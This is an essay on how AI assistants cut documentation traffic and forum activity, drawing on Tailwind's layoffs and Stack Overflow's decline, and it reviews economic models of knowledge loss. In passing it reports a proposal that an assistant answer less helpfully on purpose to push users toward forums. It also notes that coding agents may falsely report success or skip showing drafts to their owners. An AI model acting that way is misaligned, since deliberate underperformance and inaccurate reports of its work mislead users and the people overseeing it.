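Tailwind CSS is a free toolkit for styling web pages. For years its maker, Tailwind Labs, paid its engineers mostly by selling ready-made designs to developers who had come to read the documentation. In January 2026 the founder, Adam Wathan, reported that Tailwind was more popular than ever, but that visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40% and revenue by close to 80%. Fewer readers means less recognition for the volunteers who write Stack Overflow's answers, but at Tailwind it also meant less money for salaries.

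### How readers paid for the toolkit

With Tailwind, developers style a page by adding short class names, for example to centre text or add a shadow. There are too many to memorise, so developers used to look them up in the documentation.

Those pages also advertised the company's paid templates and components (pre-designed buttons, menus and page sections), which sold for a one-time price of roughly $300 to $400. A small share of readers bought them, and that money paid the people who maintained the toolkit and its documentation. In the Tighten podcast interview *AI's Impact on Open Source Funding*, Wathan calls the documentation the only place where the company could present its paid products.

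A chat assistant gives the developer the class name, and a coding agent writes it into the page without the developer having to ask for it. The developer still uses Tailwind but never sees the advertisement, and the engineers have as many bugs to fix as before.

Someone had proposed publishing the documentation as plain text that language models can read easily. Wathan left the proposal alone for about six months because it would have helped users but given them even less reason to visit the site. On 7 January 2026, after someone complained about the delay on GitHub, Wathan replied that there was "just no correlation" between making Tailwind easier to use and being able to pay for its development (quoted in Willison, 2026).

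### What the figures cover

Weichart (2026), in *adamwathan commented on Jan 7, 2026*, reproduces the replies in full. Wathan wrote that 75% of the engineering team (three of four engineers) had lost their jobs the day before because of "the brutal impact AI has had on our business".

Over the Christmas break, Wathan had calculated that monthly revenue was falling by about $15,000 a month and would drop below expenses in about six months. If so, the company was still taking in around $90,000 a month more than it spent. Wathan made the cuts early so that the company could afford generous severance pay.

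The 40% fall in visits is measured from early 2023, when revenue also peaked. Wathan didn't say how many of the remaining visits came from people. If AI agents made a quarter of them, human visits would be down by 55% (60% × 0.75 = 45% remaining). Even so, visits to the documentation fell much less than monthly questions on Stack Overflow, which dropped by 96% between November 2022 and December 2025.

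The growth in use is harder to measure. Tailwind had over 30 million downloads a week in January 2026 (Mensching, 2026, *How can Tailwind CSS be so popular yet still struggle with sustainability?*) and over 110 million by September (Wathan, 2026, *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify*). The number of developers who use it can't have more than tripled in eight months. Automated systems often download a package again when they rebuild a project, and coding agents have probably added many more downloads because they use Tailwind by default in much of the code they write. Tailwind was already common in 2025, when 51% of respondents to a survey used it, according to BetaKit's *Tailwind finds “stable, long-term home” with Shopify acquisition* (2026).

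### Lost readers or a replaced product

Fewer visits can't explain the whole fall in revenue. If visits fell by 40% and revenue by 80%, revenue per visit fell by two thirds (0.2 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.33). The table applies these percentages to invented starting numbers and a price of $300:

| | Monthly visits | Sales per 10,000 visits | Monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 1,000,000 | 5 | $150,000 |
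| Only visits fall | 600,000 | 5 | $90,000 |
| Only sales per visit fall | 1,000,000 | 1.7 | $50,000 |
| Both fall | 600,000 | 1.7 | $30,000 |

On these figures, winning back every lost reader would bring revenue back to only a third of its old level. This estimate is rough, because the readers who left may have been the most likely to buy, and some revenue came from sponsors. Still, most of the lost revenue seems to have had a cause other than the drop in visits.

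Tailwind may be selling less because assistants can now make the designs themselves. Wathan told Tighten that people use AI to create the elements they need, so fewer buy the company's. Rob Walling, the host of Startups for the Rest of Us, says in the episode *What happens when AI starts competing with your open source business?* that a few other sellers of software components have been hit hard for the same reason. All are backed by TinySeed, which invests in small software companies. There are only two to four of them, but their trouble is some evidence for this explanation, because they are unlikely to share all of Tailwind's other problems.

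In the same interview, Wathan lists several of those problems. In early 2023, developers were still discovering Tailwind or switching to it from other tools, but by 2026 almost all of them had heard of it. A company that sells each customer only one product, and only once, needs a steady supply of new customers. Rivals had also appeared, some of them free. Wathan calls AI a big part of the story but not necessarily all of it.

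The timing supports this, since revenue started to fall in early 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old and most developers didn't yet use AI tools. A shrinking number of newcomers and growing competition probably explain more of the early decline, and AI more of the later one.

Walling thinks an annual subscription would have made the decline much slower. Wathan doubts it, because customers could have downloaded everything and cancelled, and those who now prefer AI would have cancelled anyway. But he thinks team subscriptions might have made a substantial difference. So the company's pricing made it more vulnerable to losing new readers than it had to be.

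### Sponsors, then Shopify

Wathan's comments spread quickly, and companies offered money within days. On 8 January the web-hosting company Vercel, Google AI Studio, Gumroad, Lovable and Macroscope publicly committed to sponsorships, according to PPC Land's *Tech giants rush to sponsor Tailwind CSS after devastating layoffs*. A day later Mensching counted 70 corporate sponsors on Tailwind's website. At list prices they were paying $196,000 a month:

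| Level | Sponsors | Monthly price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | 34 | $5,000 | $170,000 |
| Ambassador | 4 | $2,500 | $10,000 |
| Supporter | 32 | $500 | $16,000 |

Some of this support began before the layoffs. The software company Sanity committed $30,000 in 2025 and doubled it after the layoffs, according to its *Open Source Pledge 2025* (2026). Wathan later said on *Startups for the Rest of Us* that sponsorship alone covered the company's expenses, though by then it was paying three fewer engineers.

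Wathan and Mensching both doubted that the money would last. Sponsors had got good publicity from the rescue, and sponsorship is easy to cut when a company needs to save money. Mensching recalls that donations to OpenSSL, the encryption software, dried up a year or two after the Heartbleed security flaw made it famous. Fewer visits also make sponsorship less valuable, because Tailwind Labs promises on its *Partners* page to put a sponsor's brand "in front of millions of developers".

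Mensching's alternative is a maintenance fee of $10 a month for every company that uses the package. If all of the estimated 26,000 companies paid, it would raise $260,000 a month. Three quarters of them would have to pay to match the sponsors' $196,000. That looks very optimistic, because Mensching introduced such a fee for another project and had 170 paying companies after nine months.

On 9 September 2026 Wathan announced that Tailwind Labs was joining Shopify, which makes software for online shops and relies heavily on Tailwind. BetaKit reports that the companies did not disclose the price. The toolkit remains free, and the same team maintains it. Existing customers keep the paid products, but Tailwind no longer sells them to new customers. Shopify therefore now pays for maintenance that sales to readers of the documentation used to fund.

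### A model of open source without readers

*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) examines what would happen if all open-source projects lost readers in this way. "Vibe coding" here means letting an AI agent build software and choose which existing packages to use.

In their economic model, developers invest in creating a project before they know how good it will be. Sharing it then requires a fixed investment in packaging, documentation and maintenance. They share it if the reward from its users, which can be money, reputation or a better job, covers that second investment. Existing software makes new software easier to write, so each shared project helps the next developer.

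Users choose a package and then use it either directly or through AI. If a share *v* of use goes through AI, the model assumes that

reward per user = old reward × (1 − *v*)

which means that AI users bring the maker nothing. The benefit to users is

average quality × gain from AI × (number of shared projects)^(1/σ)

where σ measures how easily one package can stand in for another. The gain from AI is (1 − *v*)^(−1/θ), where θ measures how readily people switch between direct use and AI. If people switch readily, AI doesn't need to be much better to win most of them over, so widespread use implies a smaller gain.

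Koren and colleagues set σ at about 1.5 and θ at 3 or 4. With θ = 3 and 70% of use going through AI, their formulas give these changes:

| | Developers use AI, but users still deal with projects directly | Users also go through AI |
|---|---|---|
| Projects started | +16% | −74% |
| Projects shared | no change | −70% |
| Average quality of shared projects | +5% | −5% |
| Benefit to users | +5% | −36% |

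In the last column, AI makes each package 1.49 times as useful, but having only 30% as many packages multiplies the benefit by 0.45, and lower quality multiplies it by 0.95. Together, the three factors multiply the benefit by about 0.64. AI makes new projects only about 12% cheaper to develop at first, which can't make up for a 70% lower reward.

### When the prediction fails

The outcome depends heavily on the assumption that AI users bring no reward. Koren and colleagues calculate that when 70% of use goes through AI, the average reward per user can fall by at most 11% before developers start fewer projects than before. To stay within that limit, either AI users must be worth at least 84% as much to the maker as direct users, or at least 84% of the reward must come from sources that don't depend on how people use the project, such as an employer's salary or a foundation's grant.

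Projects that firms pay for can meet the second condition. Koren and colleagues write that such funding falls well short of 84% in many parts of open source, but they don't give a figure for it. They cite a survey estimate that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly as employees' working time. Their figure of 69% for large enterprises is a share of the market for open-source services, so it doesn't measure how much firms fund projects.

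The model also keeps the cost of sharing and maintaining a project constant, although AI may reduce it. Wathan told Tighten that routine additions to Tailwind now take one message to Anthropic's Claude and about ten minutes. If AI cut this cost by the same 70% as the reward, the number of shared projects in the model would not change, and users would be about as well off as before. But AI can also create work for maintainers. Koren and colleagues cite a report by the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, that 20% of the security reports the project received in 2025 were worthless AI-generated text.

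Users could also be better off with far fewer packages if AI made each one useful enough. With 70% of use going through AI, users would break even at a gain of about 2.2 times instead of 1.49. Koren and colleagues based their value of θ partly on the trials of GitHub Copilot's autocomplete by Cui and colleagues, and the coding agents of late 2026 can do much more. But Demirer and colleagues found that even agents raised the number of software releases by only about 20%, so a gain of 2.2 times is far from certain.

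Tailwind can't serve as an independent test of the model, because Koren and colleagues used it as evidence for their assumptions. Later events don't fit those assumptions very well. AI use brought Tailwind no customers, but it helped make Tailwind so widespread that companies paid to keep it going. Some of those companies, including Google and Lovable, sell AI coding tools. Koren and colleagues propose making such payments systematic by having AI companies share subscription income with the projects their agents use, much as Spotify pays musicians.

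### How typical Tailwind is

The Decoder's *Tailwind's shattered business model is a grim warning for every business* extends the lesson to any company that relies on visits to its website. Tailwind was more exposed than most because people consulted its documentation largely for quick facts, which assistants supply well, and because it sold something they can imitate. A project that sells hosting or technical support would also lose readers, but assistants can't easily replace those services.

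Most open-source projects never had this kind of income to lose. Koren and colleagues note that of about 125 million projects on GitHub, only 10.3 million had ever received a "star", the site's equivalent of a like. Their model also largely leaves out the many people who write software because they need it themselves, as Wathan did at first, and share it without expecting much in return.

Companies now own many of the best-known web tools. In November 2026 the newsletter Web Weekly listed Astro and Deno at Cloudflare, Nuxt and Svelte at Vercel, Remix and Tailwind at Shopify, and Bun at Anthropic. These deals show that a popular tool can find a company to pay for it, which is much less likely for an obscure one. They don't show that the projects other than Tailwind had also lost readers.

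An owner can also lose interest. The cloud company DigitalOcean bought CSS-Tricks, a website where many developers learned CSS, and then seemed to neglect it, according to Web Weekly. Geoff Graham, the editor of CSS-Tricks, bought the site back from DigitalOcean in November 2026.

Developers in general still use documentation. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 68% of respondents used it for learning, though that figure doesn't show how often they opened it. Visits to Tailwind's pages may have fallen faster than visits to longer explanations of how a system works, which are harder to replace with a one-line answer.

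Projects that don't sell anything to their readers may welcome AI systems that read their documentation. On the forum of Ruby on Rails, a free framework for building websites in Ruby, *Improving LLM discoverability by introducing llms.txt, sitemap, MD routes, content negotiation* proposes much the same change that Wathan had put off. It cites a test in which 13 language models wrote 1,267 programs and never chose Ruby. The bigger worry for Rails is that assistants will steer new developers to other tools.

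## Can private answers leave everyone worse off?

A developer who switches from a forum to a chat assistant usually has a good reason, such as getting a quicker answer. But each departure makes the forum slightly less useful to the people who stay, and it may leave future assistants with less to learn from. Several mathematical models show how everyone can choose sensibly and still end up worse off. The cause of the harm differs among the models, and none of them estimates how likely the harm is.

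The model closest to Stack Overflow's situation is in *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2024). In it, one forum and one assistant compete for the same users. The forum becomes more useful as more people use it. The assistant is at its best just after training and then goes out of date, for instance when new programming packages appear. Training costs money, so the assistant's provider retrains it only when that increases profit. The title refers to the mathematician Dietrich Braess, who showed in 1968 that adding a road to a network can make journeys longer.

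### A simplified example

This simplified example uses invented numbers and leaves out much of the real model. A forum that everybody uses gives each person a benefit of 6 per round, and an empty forum gives 0. The assistant gives each person a benefit of 10 when new, but this falls by 3 every round because the provider never retrains it.

| Round | Everyone on the forum | Everyone on the assistant | Assistant's lead so far |
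|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 10 | +4 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | +5 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | +3 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | −2 |
| Total | 24 | 22 | |

Everyone moves to the assistant in round 1 because it is better. By round 3 they would all be better off on the forum, but only if they went back together. Someone who returned alone in round 4 would find nobody there to answer and would get 0 instead of the 1 they would get by staying with the assistant. The provider has no reason to retrain, because it keeps every user anyway.

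Fairly small changes reverse the result:

| Change | Total with the assistant | Total with only the forum |
|---|---|---|
| The provider retrains before round 4 | 31 | 24 |
| The assistant loses 2 points a round instead of 3 | 28 | 24 |
| A full forum gives 5 instead of 6 | 22 | 20 |
| An empty forum gives 2 instead of 0 | 27 | 24 |

In the last row, even an empty forum beats the assistant in round 4, so people go back without waiting for each other, and the forum fills up again. An empty forum probably has some value in practice, because Stack Overflow's old answers remain readable when nobody posts. But those answers mostly solve old problems, not the new ones on which an out-of-date assistant mostly fails.

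Competition would help too. Taitler and Ben-Porat's model has only one assistant, but real developers can switch to a rival, so a provider that stopped retraining would lose users even if there were no forum.

### What the theorem says

In the full model, users don't all move at once. They look at how useful each source was in the last round, and some of them choose the worse one:

share using the assistant = e^(βA) / (e^(βA) + e^(βF))

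*A* and *F* are the benefits the assistant and the forum gave in the last round, and β measures how strongly people respond to the difference. If β is 0, users split evenly between the two regardless of quality, and if it is very large, nearly everyone chooses the better one.

Taitler and Ben-Porat assume that the assistant loses value the longer it goes without training, and that the forum loses value as people leave. They also assume that a newly trained assistant is better than a full forum, but becomes worse if it goes long enough without training. They prove that, under these conditions, the provider's most profitable training schedule can give users less total value than the forum alone would have.

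The theorem shows that harm is possible but does not show that it is typical. In the paper's main worked example, a new assistant is worth three times as much as a full forum and loses half its value every round. If the provider never retrained it, users would be worse off after six rounds. But the provider's most profitable schedule includes training in seven of the 20 rounds, which leaves users better off.

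Taitler and Ben-Porat use a different example to prove that users can lose. In it, retraining costs more than the provider could ever earn back, so the provider trains the assistant only once. Some of the forum's values in this example are negative, which their assumptions rule out, but adding 0.49 to every value fixes this without changing anyone's choices or the size of the loss. After this change, a full forum is worth 1 and an empty one 0, while the assistant starts at 3.99 and declines towards 0.99.

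In the long run, the formula gives about 66% of users on the assistant and 34% on the forum. The average benefit is about 0.77, compared with 1 if everyone had stayed on the forum. Assistant users get almost as much as a full forum would have given them, so nearly all of the loss falls on the remaining forum users, who get only 0.34. Because the early gains are large, users' total benefit doesn't fall below what it would have been if everyone had stayed on the forum until after about 28 rounds.

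The paper's introduction describes assistants that run short of fresh forum answers, but the formal model leaves this out. In the model, retraining restores the assistant to full value even if nobody has posted on the forum for years. The harm therefore comes from a provider that has little reason to retrain, and it could occur even if assistants never needed forum data. Taitler and Ben-Porat (2025) do include this dependence in *Selective Response Strategies for GenAI*. They argue that a provider could gain in the long run by answering less helpfully about new technologies so that people ask the forum.

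### When better advice reduces shared knowledge

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) argue in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* that an assistant could also do harm by being too accurate. In their economic model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a type of database works, and knowledge of one's own situation, such as how a particular company has set it up. People who work out a problem for themselves learn about their own situation and also add a little to general knowledge.

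One of their examples is a software engineer who tracks down a rare fault. The engineer's main reward is a working system. A clear public explanation, on Stack Overflow for instance, would help many other developers but benefit the engineer little. If AI diagnoses the fault instead, the engineer makes less effort and adds less to the public's general knowledge.

General knowledge also goes out of date as technology changes. Acemoglu and colleagues measure it by how precisely people can estimate the current state of the world, and it develops like this:

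knowledge next period = 1 / (rate of change + 1 / (knowledge now + new contributions))

As an invented example, suppose the rate of change is 1 and knowledge and contributions are both 0.5. Knowledge then stays at 0.5 in the next period, since 1 / (1 + 1/1) = 0.5. If AI cuts contributions by 60%, to 0.2, and they stay there, knowledge eventually falls by only 28%, to about 0.36.

General knowledge disappears completely only if people keep reducing their effort as it shrinks. People in the model do this because knowing your own situation is worthless without general knowledge. For example, an engineer gains little from studying a server's logs if nobody understands the software that runs on it.

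The outcome depends on how sharply people reduce their effort when the reward for extra effort falls. Economists call this the elasticity of effort, and the critical value here is 4, at which a 10% fall in that reward would cut effort by about 34%.

| | Elasticity below 4 | Elasticity above 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately accurate AI | Knowledge settles at a lower level | Knowledge survives if there is enough to begin with, and otherwise disappears |
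| Extremely accurate AI | Knowledge settles close to zero | Knowledge disappears however much there was |

More accurate AI makes people better off at first. Beyond some point, further improvements to already good advice add little, while the loss of general knowledge does more and more harm. If the elasticity is above 4, a small improvement in accuracy can eventually cause a sudden collapse.

Better sharing of what people learn always helps in this model, but the accuracy a community can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of its size. In very large communities with an elasticity above 4, the best level of accuracy is more than 80% of the level that causes collapse. Acemoglu and colleagues stress that the best level stays away from the tipping point, but this margin is small enough that a regulator who didn't know where that point was could overshoot it.

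### How well this fits programming

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured the elasticity the result depends on. A value above 4 seems high for people whose employers expect them to fix the problem either way. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves say that professional standards, such as minimum years of medical training, limit how far effort can fall. Software has less of this protection because, as Han and colleagues point out, it is not a licensed profession like medicine or law.

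The collapse in questions on Stack Overflow doesn't measure this elasticity either, because developers who post less can still put as much effort into a problem as before and keep the solution private. The model can allow for a looser link between effort and public knowledge. If halving effort reduced someone's public contribution by only about 30%, for example, the critical elasticity would rise from 4 to 8. But even this version doesn't cover a developer who works just as hard and stops posting.

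*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* also criticises the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. A chat assistant can both diagnose one company's fault and explain how a library works. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in two versions of their model. In one, AI also helps people pool what they know, and the main result holds as long as this effect isn't too strong. In the other, AI generates some new general knowledge by itself. General knowledge then never falls to zero, although more accurate advice still reduces it.

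They consider this second version most realistic where a computer can check the results, as in games or formal proofs. Much of programming is like this, because tests can check code. This version also assumes that the amount of AI-generated knowledge stays fixed as advice gets more accurate. In programming, the same improvements could increase both the amount of knowledge and the accuracy of advice, and general knowledge could then grow.

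Robbins raises a different objection in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*. In the model, everyone in a generation is identical and generations never overlap, so there are no older people to pass on what they know. Robbins argues that including them would change the results about when knowledge survives. Software teams do have senior members who explain things to newcomers, although this helps the public only if some of them also write publicly.

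### Models that learn from their own output

In a third model, from *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026), AI becomes less useful as more people rely on it. This happens through model collapse, in which a language model trained on text that earlier models wrote gets worse as rare facts and unusual phrasing gradually drop out.

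People work in pairs and share the benefit of what they produce equally. Each person can do their half of the work, leave it to AI, or do nothing. AI costs less effort, but the quality of its work falls as more people use it. In one of the paper's illustrations, a product made entirely by people is worth 4.5 to each partner. Doing half the work personally costs 2, and using AI costs 1.5. With these values, the long-run outcomes are:

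| Loss of AI quality if everyone uses it | Who uses AI | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| No AI available | Nobody | 2.5 |
| 0 | Everyone | 3.0 |
| 0.4 | Everyone | 2.6 |
| 0.8 | Everyone | 2.2 |
| 2 | Half | 2.25 |

When the loss is 0.8, everyone would be better off if nobody used AI. But nobody goes back to doing the work, because a person who did would put in 0.5 more effort and gain only 0.4, half of the improvement.

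With a loss of 2, some people still do the work themselves. Baumann and colleagues prove that AI always leaves people worse off in cases like this one, where people would have done the work without AI and some still do it with AI available. Those who still work put in the same effort as before, but some of their partners now contribute less, so they are worse off. AI users can't be better off than they are, or more people would switch.

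AI leaves people better off when it does work that nobody would do without it, because even mediocre work is better than none. Baumann and colleagues put automated code documentation in this group. Volunteers wrote forum answers for years without AI, so forum answers are among the tasks where AI can leave people worse off.

The argument's weak point is the assumption that AI gets worse as more people use it. Many more developers used AI tools in 2025 than in 2023, yet the tools improved a great deal. More human-written training data might have made them better still, but any loss of quality was smaller than the gains from other sources. Companies can also filter out some bad code before training because it often fails when run, though wrong explanations are harder to filter.

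Frequent retraining protects users in Taitler and Ben-Porat's model, but it may also have a drawback. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies AI that learns from people while people learn from it. If the AI updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves what people learn across a broad range of settings. Separate systems trained on local or topic-specific material improved learning in every setting the paper considered.

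### Do models need new forum answers?

Models have improved quickly at programming while new forum posts have almost stopped. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 it was about 50 minutes for the best models and had been doubling about every seven months. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure for METR with tasks that would take people far longer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

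*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could make the time horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the rapid growth is much more certain than the horizons themselves.

Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training strengthens whatever worked. This doesn't require anyone to post on a forum. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates the faster progress to the "reasoning models" of 2024 and warns that it may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to check. In METR's update, models were weaker where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

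This is strong evidence that models don't need a steady supply of new forum posts to get better at programming in general. It is weaker evidence that they can do without forum advice that no test can check, such as which of two libraries will be easier to maintain. It is also weaker for facts that didn't exist when the model was trained, because practice on old software can't teach a model that a function was renamed in last month's version of a library.

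Forum data was certainly important for training earlier models. Han and colleagues note that Stack Exchange text was a core part of the training data for LLaMA and for models trained on a public collection called The Pile, the last generation whose makers openly described their data. OpenAI's 2024 partnership with Stack Overflow suggests that it valued the site's content, but most of that content was the archive, so the deal is little evidence of how valuable new questions are.

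Models also learn from public source code, which may be why Stack Overflow questions fell more for languages with more GitHub projects. Models learn from documentation too, and the makers of a new tool can write their documentation for models to read, as some Rails users have proposed.

Users' conversations may be the most direct replacement for forum posts. When a developer pastes in an error message, tries the assistant's suggestion and replies that it failed, the conversation records a question, an answer and whether the answer worked. A coding agent can record the same information along with the test results. Providers can learn from these records where their terms allow it. But many developers leave without saying that their code now works, and a fix that passes the current tests may still have flaws that another expert would have criticised on a forum.

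The number of lost questions is also a poor guide to how much useful training data models lost. Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat (2026), in *From Competition to Collaboration*, compared Stack Exchange questions by how many views they attracted and by how hard their wording was for three small language models to predict. The hardest questions to predict were often not the popular ones. If models learn more from text that is hard to predict, many of the questions that disappeared first would have been of little use for training, because they were easy and on well-covered subjects. However, Fono and colleagues measured how predictable the start of each question was, which doesn't show that training on its answers would improve a model. A question may be hard to predict just because it is badly written.

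### New versions, rare languages and older tools

Models seem to be less accurate on recent and unusual subjects. In the test by Kabir and colleagues, GPT-3.5 made more errors on recent questions and on unpopular ones. Han and colleagues cite research that finds the same weakness with rare programming languages.

Neither result shows that forum posts are what the models lacked, since a rare language also has little public code and documentation. GPT-3.5 also relied largely on its training data, whereas newer assistants can search the web, and a coding agent can read the source code of the library installed on the developer's computer. Renamed functions are therefore a smaller problem than in 2023, because the new name is usually written down somewhere.

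Undocumented faults are harder to resolve, such as when two products work separately but fail together. The source code may be secret, and an agent may not be able to reproduce the conditions. Unless whoever finds the cause publishes it, or a provider learns from their conversation with an assistant, the next developer has to find it again.

Assistants may also slow the spread of new tools by recommending the ones they handle best. Suppose a new library would save a team 10 hours a year, but the assistant's mistakes with it would waste 15. The team sensibly keeps the old library. If many teams do the same, they publish little code that uses the new one, so the next generation of models may also handle it poorly.

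The test cited on the Rails forum, in which models never chose Ruby, is some evidence of steering. But Ruby is an old language with a large archive of answers, so the models seem to have defaulted to the most common choices rather than avoided languages with little training data. The test also shows only what models choose when no language is specified, and a developer can ask for Ruby. New tools can still spread if people want them enough, as OpenAI's API did after ChatGPT's release.

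### Good models and people who can't read the answers

Even if future models are excellent, private answers can leave some people worse off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 developers run into the same undocumented fault. Each would need two hours to solve it with an assistant that doesn't know the cause, but only ten minutes with a published solution. Writing that solution up takes 20 minutes.

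| Who benefits from the first solution | Total time for all 100 |
|---|---|
| Everyone, through a public page | 19 hours |
| The 60 who use the same assistant, if it learns from the first conversation | 92 hours |
| Nobody else | 200 hours |

In the second row, the assistant's 60 users lose nothing, and its provider gets a better model. The other 40 developers spend a total of 80 hours on a problem that someone has already solved. If they all used a second assistant that also learned from its first conversation, the total would be about 20 hours, nearly as low as with the public page.

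That comparison assumes that the assistants learn immediately. A public page can help the next reader within minutes, whereas a provider that learns through retraining may take months to do the same. If most of the 100 developers encounter the fault within a week of the update that caused it, retraining will come too late for nearly all of them.

Some people would lose even if assistants learned instantly from their conversations. They include developers in countries that a provider doesn't serve, people who can't afford the best models, and companies that forbid staff to send code to outside services. Smaller AI companies and researchers would also lose, because they could download Stack Overflow's archive but can't get another company's conversations. The people who maintain a library would no longer see which parts of it confuse users, unless the provider told them.

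Conversely, if machine-written answers filled a busy public forum, everyone could still read it, but the answers would be less reliable and future models might learn their mistakes. The supply of good training data and the supply of good public answers therefore need separate measures. The time horizon is evidence of how capable models are, but it doesn't measure how much a developer without access to them can find out.

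## What Stack Overflow and others are building instead

Cornelißen reports that the news that Stack Overflow was receiving fewer than 1,000 questions a month drew about 700 comments on the programmers' site Hacker News on 28 October 2026. The next day the company published *The reports of Stack Overflow's death are greatly exaggerated*, which Slashdot quotes at length. In it, the company's head of community argues that people still use the site's knowledge but reach it in other ways. Its posts help to train AI models, and assistants search them, so an answer in a code editor may have started as a post on Stack Overflow. The head of community adds that the public site is only one part of a company that now sells knowledge services to businesses.

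The first argument holds for old answers, since a developer who asks an assistant how to exit Vim probably benefits from what volunteers wrote in 2012. But it leaves open who will write the equivalent pages for this year's tools. According to the post, developers also report asking more advanced questions. Advanced questions make up a larger share of the total, but their number fell by 87% in three years, by the earlier estimate from Han and colleagues' figures.

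In ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* (2026), Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, insists that "Stack is far from dead", while many developers in the same article treat the site as an archive. Both can be right, because the company could do well even if the public archive never grew again. The passages on Slashdot describe products but give no figures for revenue, profit or customers, so they don't show how well the business is doing.

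### Selling access to the archive

Stack Overflow announced a data agreement with Google in February 2024 and another with OpenAI that May. The prices are not public. Under its agreement, OpenAI gets the site's content through a paid data service, uses it to improve its models, and credits the Stack Overflow community inside ChatGPT.

Since the Creative Commons licence lets anyone copy the posts, Stack Overflow is mainly selling convenient and up-to-date access. Its *Ongoing community data protection* (2024) describes the agreements as subscriptions that bring in recurring revenue. A partner that stops paying must retrain its models without the data. To make others pay, the company blocks some automated visitors, limits download rates, and restricts access to its long-term archives. It complained that AI companies were trying harder to get the content anyway.

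At September 2026's rate, Stack Overflow would gain about 11,600 questions a year, or 0.06% of the 18.1 million it already had in 2019. AI companies are therefore paying almost entirely for the old archive. Their money can keep that archive online for everyone who reads it, but the people who wrote the posts receive none of it, so it gives nobody a new reason to write. The restrictions may make the archive harder to use for researchers and small companies, who have relied on the free bulk files.

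Contributors objected to the OpenAI agreement as soon as it was announced. Some asked whether "improve its AI models" meant training on their posts. Others pointed out that the licence requires credit for individual authors, while the announcement promised credit only to the community. A few tried to delete or deface their own answers, and the company suspended accounts. According to ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit*, Chandrasekar called this unacceptable behaviour and said the protesters numbered in the "low hundreds" out of 100 million users.

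That comparison makes the protest look smaller than it was, because most of those 100 million people have never written an answer. Kim and colleagues counted 20,650 people who habitually answered questions in the year before ChatGPT's release. If 300 people protested and all of them belonged to that group, they would be only about 1.5% of it, but losing them would matter more than losing 300 random visitors.

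The contributors' complaint about credit is stronger than their complaint about the company selling their posts. The site's terms let the company use posts commercially, as does the Creative Commons licence. But a model's reply may draw on thousands of posts, which makes it hard to credit each author, and courts are still deciding when training on a text requires permission. Deleting answers was a poor remedy because it took them away from human readers, while AI companies may already have had copies.

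### AI Assist and Stack Internal

Stack Overflow has offered AI Assist on its public site since 2025. InfoQ's *AI Coding Agents Get a Stack Overflow of Their Own* (2026) groups it with earlier tools that let people search the existing questions and answers in ordinary language. Voters have checked the original posts, but nobody votes on AI Assist's reply before the asker reads it. AI Assist can make the archive easier to use, but it adds to it only if someone it can't help then posts a question.

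Stack Internal is a private question-and-answer site for a single company. Employees write answers, accept the ones that worked, and vote and comment on them, much as people do on the public site. Stack Overflow's *Worst coder in the world goes agentic* (2026) explains that a company can also connect its AI agents to these answers. A new version, launched in September 2026, records where information came from and refers anything that needs checking to an expert on the staff.

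This arrangement produces new knowledge and gives people a reason to contribute. At Stack Overflow, the employees who gain the most points each week get a mention in the chief executive's email. But only a company's own staff and agents can read the result. The public loses out when an employee works out why two widely used products fail together and explains it only to colleagues. Questions about the company's own systems are no such loss, because employees could never have posted them on a forum.

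In September 2026, the company also brought back Developer Story, which lets developers show employers their expertise and contributions. It could give experts a better reason to answer in public, since a useful answer might help them get a job. But if Ching is right that AI has made good-looking answers less impressive, employers may not give those answers much weight.

### Stack Overflow for Agents

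The company's most ambitious attempt to collect new public knowledge is Stack Overflow for Agents, a database that coding agents search and add to directly. It launched in beta on 10 June 2026. Stack Overflow (2026) gives the example of an agent in San Francisco that spends 20 minutes on a problem an agent in London solved five minutes earlier. What the London agent learned is lost when its session ends.

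The service is supposed to work like this:

1. An agent searches the database before it starts on something unfamiliar.
2. If it finds nothing and solves the problem itself, it drafts a post and shows it to the person who runs it.
3. Other agents that try the solution report whether it worked as written, worked with changes, or failed.
4. These reports, along with votes and replies, build up around the post, so later agents can see what worked and under which conditions.

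An agent can post an unsolved question, a "Today I Learned" note about a fault and its cause, or a "Blueprint", which is a design reusable in many projects. Each agent belongs to someone with a Stack Overflow account, and its record affects that person's reputation.

InfoQ reports that a person must review and approve each post. The company itself says only that an instruction file tells the agent to show its draft to its owner, which an agent could fail to do. The owner may also approve a draft without reading it closely. Reports from other agents matter more than the owner's approval because they could catch mistakes the author missed, as a second expert could on the old site.

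Those reports could be more useful than votes, because voters often judge an answer only by reading it, whereas an agent can run the code. But Velosa (2026), in *Stack Overflow Built a Platform for AI Agents*, points out that agents can wrongly conclude that they have succeeded.

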